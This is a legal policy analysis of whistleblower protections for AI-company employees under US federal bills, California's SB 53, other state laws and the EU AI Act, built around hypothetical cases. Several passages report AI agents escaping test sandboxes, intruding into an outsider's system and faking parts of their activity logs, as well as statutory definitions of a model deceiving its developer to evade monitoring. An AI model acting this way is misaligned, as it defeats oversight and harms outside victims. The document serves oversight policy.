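Retaliation protection may not be enough to persuade an employee to speak if she has signed a confidentiality agreement. LawAI explains that courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against whistleblowers on public policy grounds. But the agreement may deter her even if the company never sues anyone, because she has to decide whether to report before she knows what a court would do. If she guesses wrong, she may owe damages, and even if she guesses right, she may first have to pay for a lawyer.

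Few people refuse to sign such an agreement when they start a job. A company may have written it broadly out of caution, without meaning to silence anyone, but an employee reading it cannot tell whether that is so.

Section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from reporting violations. LawAI doubts that such wording covers an agreement with an individual employee that is not part of a wider company policy. It prefers the approach of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes any agreement to waive an employee's rights under the Act unenforceable. The California ban also applies only to reports of violations, which leaves a further gap for the evaluator in Case A.

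### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company can sue an employee who wrongfully discloses one, and prosecutors can charge her with a crime.

AI companies do bring such cases. xAI sued a former engineer who planned to join OpenAI, and accused OpenAI of encouraging other xAI employees to steal confidential information (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). A judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without allowing xAI to amend it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). These disputes were between competitors and did not involve whistleblowing, but an employee thinking of copying documents for a regulator will probably have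 heard of them.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The employee in Case B can qualify because she suspects that her company deceived its investors. The evaluator in Case A wants to prevent an accident, so she would not qualify unless she also suspected that someone was breaking the law.

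Even an employee who qualifies may have to defend herself in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because the facts did not yet show whether he had met the conditions. The immunity also covers only trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract.

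The evaluator can reduce this risk by leaving out technical details at first. She could tell an agency that the company will run a cyber test on a certain date and that the network has a live outside connection. The company would struggle to show that this is a valuable trade secret. Including a network diagram or the test's source code would be much riskier, though an inspector might need them to decide whether she is right.

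Companies have good reasons to keep such things confidential. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's algorithms or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy) by hiring its employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

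These objections to publication are strong, but they are much weaker against a confidential report to a government office that can store it securely. LawAI suggests that if companies worry about their secrets, lawmakers could protect only reports to a designated office of this kind. This would be a fair compromise if the office acted on the reports it received, but if it did not, employees could not report elsewhere without losing their protection.

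### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or S. 1792, which Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. One of them, Democrat Chris Coons, said he had long been concerned that technology companies know much more than regulators and the public about the risks of their products (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

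The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and is not limited to frontier developers. It would protect them if they reasonably believe that they are reporting one of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development or use of AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
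- a security lapse that could allow someone to steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators, so the bill would offer little help in a dispute like the one between Tomek Korbak and OpenAI over his contact with METR.

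As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that she would not receive a whistleblower award.

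The bill generally gives an employee six years to sue in court, but she must first complain to the Department of Labor. For that complaint, the bill adopts the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. The bill does not set a longer deadline, so an employee who relied on the six-year limit could lose her claim before reaching a court.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about an appropriate response. They call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and argue that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. In Case A, the managers would say that they had considered the evaluator's objection and judged the isolation adequate. This is less of a problem than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because under the bill the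 evaluator would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But she would still have to defend her judgment of the response as well as of the danger.

They also want the bill to cover people who test a developer's models but work for someone else. An evaluator at an independent organisation may see that a developer has reported only its favourable results. If the developer does not pay her, it is not her employer under the bill, so the bill would not stop the developer from ending her access to its models in retaliation.

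Gitau and colleagues also propose amendments to address major pressures on AI employees. Double back pay may not include shares that an employee has yet to earn, which can be worth more than her salary. An employee on a work visa may also fear losing her right to stay in the country. Because the bill contains no fines, they suggest penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $500 million for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

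The bill would also leave the trade secret problem unsolved. It protects only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that an employee acted unlawfully when she put trade secrets in a danger report. The bill counts a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal, so it is doubtful that reporting such a failure would count as reporting a "suspected violation of law" under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Congress could remove the doubt by extending that Act's immunity to confidential danger reports.

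### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a formal vote but that any senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

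In June, Grassley and Coons had already proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so legislators often try to attach other measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also praised it for covering contractors, but this does not seem to be an important difference, since S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

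The Great American AI Act is a much broader proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released it in June as a 269-page discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Companies that failed to comply could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the stronger proposal.

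The draft could also help employees by giving them more violations to report. If the evaluator's company had to publish and follow a safety framework, and the framework promised to isolate cyber tests, she could report a failure to isolate them as a breach of federal law, without relying on a danger standard. But for three years the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, though California employees might have fewer violations of state AI rules to report.

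### No new office

S. 1792 would protect an employee who reports to "the appropriate regulatory official", but it does not identify that official, create an office to receive reports about AI, or require anyone to assess her report. The Department of Labor would handle complaints about retaliation, not the danger that prompted the report. An amendment with nearly identical protections would presumably have the same gap. The Great American AI Act would create a route for reporting critical incidents to federal regulators, but the reporting duty that Lau and colleagues describe falls on companies.

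LawAI found that S. 1792 met almost all of its recommendations for an AI whistleblower law, but the bill lacks the formal reporting process it recommended, such as a hotline or a designated government office. LawAI points out that Congress has often told an agency to set up such a process when protecting workers who report hazards, including railway workers. It suggested that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could take the reports if the bureau continued to collect safety information from frontier developers.

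Without a designated office, the evaluator in Case A would have to choose an agency herself. She could not be sure the bill would protect her if she went to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, because the centre does not regulate anyone. The bill would clearly protect her if she wrote to a member of Congress, but the member's staff would then have to find someone able to assess the network before the test.

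## What reporting routes have US states created for AI?

California has gone furthest in giving employees of AI developers a specific office to warn. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and created two reporting routes. Some employees of frontier developers can report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General with protection from retaliation, even if nobody has broken a law. The developers themselves must report the most serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also accepts incident reports from the public. The Act does not give either office the power to order a developer to stop a dangerous test. New York and Illinois have passed similar incident-reporting laws.

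### The companies and risks covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's duties apply to large developers, whether or not they are publicly traded.

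In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. At least the xAI classification is out of date, because SpaceX has since bought xAI and SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the revenue threshold for large developers. Outsiders cannot easily check who meets the computing threshold, because the Act does not require developers to publish the figure.

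The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
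- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from lawful federal government activity and from information already publicly available in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however much damage they do.

A "critical safety incident" is a narrower idea, because in most cases the harm must already have happened. The Act lists four kinds:

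- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

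### Employee reports to the Attorney General

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks that this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, and that a court may have to decide exactly who is covered. Security staff have a good argument that they are covered, because the part of the Act that protects employees counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property.

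A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Other employees can report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law.

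The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that covered employees can use for either kind of report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the office must refer calls to the appropriate government authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. LawAI says the route to the Attorney General has no confidentiality requirement, which seems to overlook this rule, though its concern is reasonable for later stages of an investigation. The state's public records law does not apply to covered employees' reports, so a journalist or competitor cannot use it to obtain them.

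SB 53 also restricts agreements with individual employees, which section 1102.5 might not cover. A frontier developer cannot make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

Large developers must let covered employees report the same matters anonymously through an internal process. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. The Attorney General has no similar duty to send updates, so an employee may learn more about her complaint's progress from the company than from the state.

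An employee can use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that the Act does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and identifying one may be easy if few people are eligible to use the process.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. A court can order temporary relief early in the case if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If the employee wins, the court can also award legal costs. The Act offers no whistleblower award.

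In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay or compensation and does not override arbitration agreements, as the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would. The lack of specified compensation matters less than it might, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, and LawAI says an employee could win damages. LawAI puts the state's own penalty for retaliation at $10,000. That is too little to deter a company with revenue of $500 million.

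Devin Kim cannot use SB 53 in his lawsuit against xAI, since the company fired him more than three months before the Act took effect. Today, a covered employee who warned a manager about biological weapons would have a simpler case than his, because she would not have to identify a law the company was breaking.

### Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three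 months.

Members of the public can also report incidents, and the Act does not exclude employees. But it does not list OES among the recipients to whom a covered employee can report a danger, so an employee who files an incident report there has to rely on section 1102.5 for protection. That section protects her only if she reasonably believes she is disclosing a violation. If she reports an incident three days after the company discovers it, there may be no violation to disclose, because the company still has 12 days to report it.

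| | Employee report | Critical safety incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Covered employees may | Frontier developers must; members of the public may |
| Main state recipient | Attorney General | OES |
| Subject | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | One of the four kinds of incident |
| Deadline for filing | None in SB 53 | 15 days for developers, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent; none for the public |
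| Required response | Refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority | Review developers' reports; reviewing the public's is optional |
| Possible next steps | Share the report with other authorities; sue a large developer for a violation | Share the report with other authorities |

Both offices can pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act. The penalties apply only to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no penalty under the Act for failing to do so.

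OES will also need people who can judge technical reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined OES, so the office has begun to acquire this expertise.

### Cases A and C under SB 53

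The evaluator in Case A, who thinks her company is about to run a cyber test on a poorly isolated network, is probably a covered employee. No incident has happened, so she has nothing to report to OES. She can warn the Attorney General only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a catastrophic risk.

The type of harm she fears fits the definition well, because a model that escaped and attacked other systems would be evading control and carrying out a cyberattack without oversight. The scale would be harder to show. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, so that example alone would not suggest more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would help if she explained what a model could reach from her company's network, particularly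 if that includes hospitals or software that thousands of companies use.

If her employer is a large developer, she may not have to predict casualties. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the framework promises to isolate cyber tests, running one on a poorly isolated network would violate state law. She could then report a violation rather than only a danger, and section 1102.5 would let her send that report to any government agency. She would also have a better claim to immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which covers reports of suspected violations. But the company writes its own framework, and if it has promised only "appropriate" isolation, its managers will say they provided it.

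The Attorney General might ask a court to stop the test under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. The office would need technical evidence quickly, so the evaluator should consider also contacting the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. SB 53 does not define "a federal authority", but the ordinary meaning would include the centre. LawAI is less sure that the phrase includes members of Congress.

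In Case C, an AI agent has entered an outsider's computer system and management has not told the victim. An intrusion that injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm is a critical safety incident only if the agent deceived its developer in the way the Act describes. Otherwise the company has no duty to tell OES. An employee could still submit the public form, but OES could decline to review it, and she might have no protection.

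She would do better to look for a violation to report to the Attorney General. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the company had assured the public that none of its agents had escaped its controls, her evidence could show that the assurance was false. She could also report the intrusion itself if she had reasonable cause to believe it broke a computer crime law.

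The Act does not require the company or the state to tell the victim. The Attorney General's office could pass her report to the FBI, which can issue a warning, but the Act leaves that decision to the office.

SB 53's ban on false statements also helps the employee in Case B, whose company falsely claimed to have completed a safety evaluation. The SEC would have to show that the claim mattered to investors. The Attorney General would instead have to show that it was materially false and concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's framework.

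### Why the Act covers so few people and incidents

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom argued that SB 1047 focused only on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 passed a year later, after amendments in its last weeks that the Assembly committee says were meant "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

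The public record does not explain why contractors were removed from the whistleblower protections. Winshell's (2025) investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that opponents had strongly objected to early drafts of the whistleblower section. Asked about the late changes, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson later said his office could not answer questions about who had been involved. Wiener defended the bill more generally in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, saying he had worked hard with Newsom on a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

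Dropping contractors seriously weakens the Act. LawAI says frontier companies often use them to attack their models in search of faults and to run safety evaluations, so some of the people most likely to notice a danger have no protection under the Act. Restricting danger reports to safety staff is easier to defend. LawAI criticises this restriction but accepts that these employees are well placed to assess risks and will probably send better-informed reports. Still, a software engineer who discovers a dangerous fault may have to persuade a safety colleague to report it for her.

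Luskin calls the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion arbitrary and difficult to prove. It will deter people, as she says, because nobody can calculate the casualties from an accident that has never happened. The Act's list of incidents determines which employees it covers, and those employees can report a danger before any harm occurs. Luskin is wrong to suggest that one of the listed incidents must happen first.

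The newsletter essay *More on SB 53* makes the opposite criticism, warning that the whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects" and noting that California already had significant general protections. But those protections cover only violations, so without SB 53 a California employee would have no comparable right to report a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

### Signs of use

OES has opened its portal, where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. Cal OES's page linking to the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not give the number of reports received. From 1 January 2027, OES must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports. Both summaries will contain only anonymised totals. Until they appear, outsiders have no official figures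 on whether any employee has used the Act.

The Hugging Face break-in was the Act's first major test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED said this was partly because the Act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack.

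Arnold and Llerena considered it arguable in July that the models had deceived OpenAI, but doubted that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. After Snow testified, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding greatly strengthens the argument for deception but does not settle how much the catastrophic risk had increased. The episode shows that the definition is flawed, because a developer must decide whether an incident reveals a greater catastrophic risk before it has any duty to tell the state, even though the state may need the report to judge that risk.

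In February 2026 an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating the Act. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. It replied that the extra safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy.

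The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In this dispute, the Midas Project could only compare published documents, but an employee might know how the company interpreted the safeguards before the release and whether its experts actually agreed about the model's autonomy.

Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, Mission Local reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Later that month OpenAI, which had once opposed the Act, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the state should amend the Act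 "to expand safeguards".

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define the term identically, so developers would probably not have to report the intrusion in Case C in any of them. New York will require developers to report faster, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

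Employees in New York and Illinois have an advantage over those in California when no incident has happened yet. Both states' general whistleblower laws set no minimum number of casualties for a danger report and do not limit protection to safety staff. The evaluator in Case A would therefore have a stronger claim to protection in either state than under SB 53. But SB 53 is clearer about where employees can take a warning about AI, since it names the Attorney General and opens a hotline to them.

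### Federal preemption

Congress can override (preempt) state laws, and SB 53 includes a provision that it gives way to federal law if that happens. The draft Great American AI Act would impose a three-year override. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the federal government block the release of some unsafe models. The senators had not published a text by 14 September.

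The wording of any such law would determine which routes survive. A ban on state regulation of AI development would almost certainly end the duties to follow a safety framework and report incidents, so employees could no longer report violations under section 1102.5. California could defend SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers as an employment rule, though a court might disagree because the protection applies only to frontier developers. The general laws in New York and Illinois would be safer because they cover every industry.

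Employees could gain from preemption if Congress replaced the state duties with strong federal ones. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal statutes, so an evaluator in California could report a developer that failed to take the required care to prevent a catastrophe. She would be worse off if Congress cancelled the state duties and left only voluntary guidance.

The administration can also challenge state laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. The department would have to persuade a judge that a particular law was invalid, since the order itself did not repeal any.

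SB 53 lets companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's if OES decides that the federal rules are at least equivalent. OES can approve federal guidance as well as laws, and a developer that chooses to follow approved guidance violates SB 53 if it does not comply. OES could therefore make the voluntary federal practices of October 2026, which cover near-misses as well as incidents, binding on companies that opted in. Those companies could then send their reports only to the federal government, which would be a drawback for California.

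## What can insiders report to regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

In the European Union, an insider can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The office has technical staff, and the Commission can restrict a dangerous model. EU law protects the insider from retaliation only if the report concerns a breach, while British law protects many reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law. But the British government's AI testers are not on the official list of bodies that workers can report to, and they have no power over companies.

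### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The Commission opened its online reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first AI-specific whistleblowing channel. AIWI advised the AI Office on the tool's policies, so it is not a fully independent judge of them.

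According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the tool, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Through a secure inbox, they can answer the office's questions and follow the case while remaining anonymous. This is particularly useful for technical reports, which the office may be unable to assess without asking for more detail.

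According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether it has authority over the matter. It reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI says three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties.

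The European Commission has a separate tool for general complaints about breaches of the Act, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*. It requires complainants to identify themselves, so it is important that employees use the right form.

According to AIWI, when the tool opened, the Commission also invited information about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The office may therefore read a report about a danger even if no rule has been broken. However, the law protects whistleblowers for a narrower range of reports than the Commission invited.

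### What the Commission can do with a report

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a Europe-wide risk. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the market.

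Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

These powers allow the EU to act on reports made through the tool. The AI Office has some of the necessary expertise, and the Commission has the authority to use it. In the United States, expertise and authority are split between two bodies, with specialists at the government's AI testing centre and the power to demand records at the SEC.

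The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the safety requests followed incidents in which models broke out of their test environments.

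An insider's evidence is especially valuable once a company has answered such a request. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that it isolates all its cyber tests, but an evaluator knows it does not. The Commission can fine the company for the misleading answer without proving that any test was dangerous.

The AI Office may struggle to handle many such cases at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. It has not yet announced a fine or a restriction on a general-purpose model, so it is unclear how quickly it would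 act on an insider's warning.

### Protection under the Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to write it into national law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*), and has applied since 2 August 2026.

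For the tool's first eight months, therefore, employees who reported breaches of the AI Act could not be certain of protection. The Commission described confidentiality as their main safeguard. The Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security, so it protected an employee whose report also concerned a breach in one of those fields. AIWI argued that the AI Act was itself a product safety law and that the Directive covered it from the start, but an employee would have had to risk testing that argument in court.

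The Directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can go to a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office without telling the company first. The Directive also protects employees who raise the matter only internally, which the US Dodd-Frank Act does not.

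An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. Whistleblowers can disclose trade secrets if this is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest, according to Koivula and Koch's overview of the Directive for AI employees. Neither an employment contract nor an arbitration agreement can waive these rights (European Parliament).

The Directive also protects people who go to the press after the authorities have failed to act within the deadline, or who do so immediately because they reasonably believe that a breach poses an imminent danger to the public. Koivula and Koch warn that national laws often restrict this option.

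### Case A under the AI Act

The evaluator in Case A thinks her company is about to run a cyber test on a poorly isolated network. In the United States, she has trouble identifying a law that the company is breaking. The AI Act gives her one if the company's model has "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

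Article 55 gives the providers of these models four main duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from its development, sale or use;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty is the most useful to her because it explicitly covers development. She could report that the company is failing to reduce the risk that a model will escape during a test and attack computers in Europe. Her managers would reply that they assessed the test's isolation and found it adequate. She is protected if she has reasonable grounds to believe that they are breaching the duty, even if she cannot prove them wrong.

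The Directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", so she can report before the test starts, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, such as a risk assessment that satisfies the wording of Article 55 but ignores an obvious live connection to the internet.

The company's best defence is that it has not yet put the model on the European market. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether risks arising only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The evaluator could point to the word "development" in Article 55 and to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, under which a model's life cycle begins with its main training run. Her argument would be strongest if the company already sold an earlier version of the same model in Europe, and much weaker if the company had never offered the model there and did not plan to.

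Even if the Act applies, the Commission may be unable to stop the test. The AI Office has 14 working days to decide whether it has authority, and the test may be over by then. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model covers its availability on the market, not laboratory experiments. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has revealed serious grounds for concern. An urgent letter from the AI Office might still persuade the managers to postpone the test, since they would know that the Commission could later fine the company.

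### Cases B and C under the AI Act

In Case B, a company falsely told investors that it had completed a safety evaluation. The employee could report the missing evaluation itself as a breach of Article 55, whether or not investors cared about it.

Case C, in which an AI agent has entered an outsider's system and management has not told the victim, is harder to classify. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An intrusion in which the agent only viewed the system's contents might not meet this definition.

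The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, helps fill this gap. Under its safety chapter, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the AI Office within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. If one of them hid such a breach, an employee could use this deadline to argue that the company had not reported it "without undue delay". But the Code does not require the company to tell the victim.

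### Gaps in national laws

An employee who suffers retaliation has to rely on the national law that implements the Directive, and these laws vary. According to Koivula and Koch, the Commission found in 2024 that several countries needed to improve their coverage of breaches and their measures against retaliation.

The Directive has an annex listing many of the EU laws it covers, but legislators did not add the AI Act to it. They relied instead on Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the Directive to reports of violations of the Act. If a country copied the annex into its own law and has not updated it, that law might not mention the AI Act. An employee there could ask a court to interpret the national law in line with Article 87, but a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer. Before she gives her name, she should ask a local lawyer whether the national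 law now includes the AI Act.

An insider should also check that the rule she has in mind already applies. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

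### An employee in San Francisco

People outside the EU can use the tool, and many of those who know most about frontier models work in California. But the Directive protects only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch's overview suggests that it would still cover a researcher who moved from Paris to San Francisco on a French contract, but not a colleague there on a Californian contract.

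American law gives little protection to employees who report to EU regulators. California's section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of European law, and SB 53 does not protect danger reports made to the AI Office. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures to American officials, so an employee who sends confidential documents to EU regulators cannot count on it.

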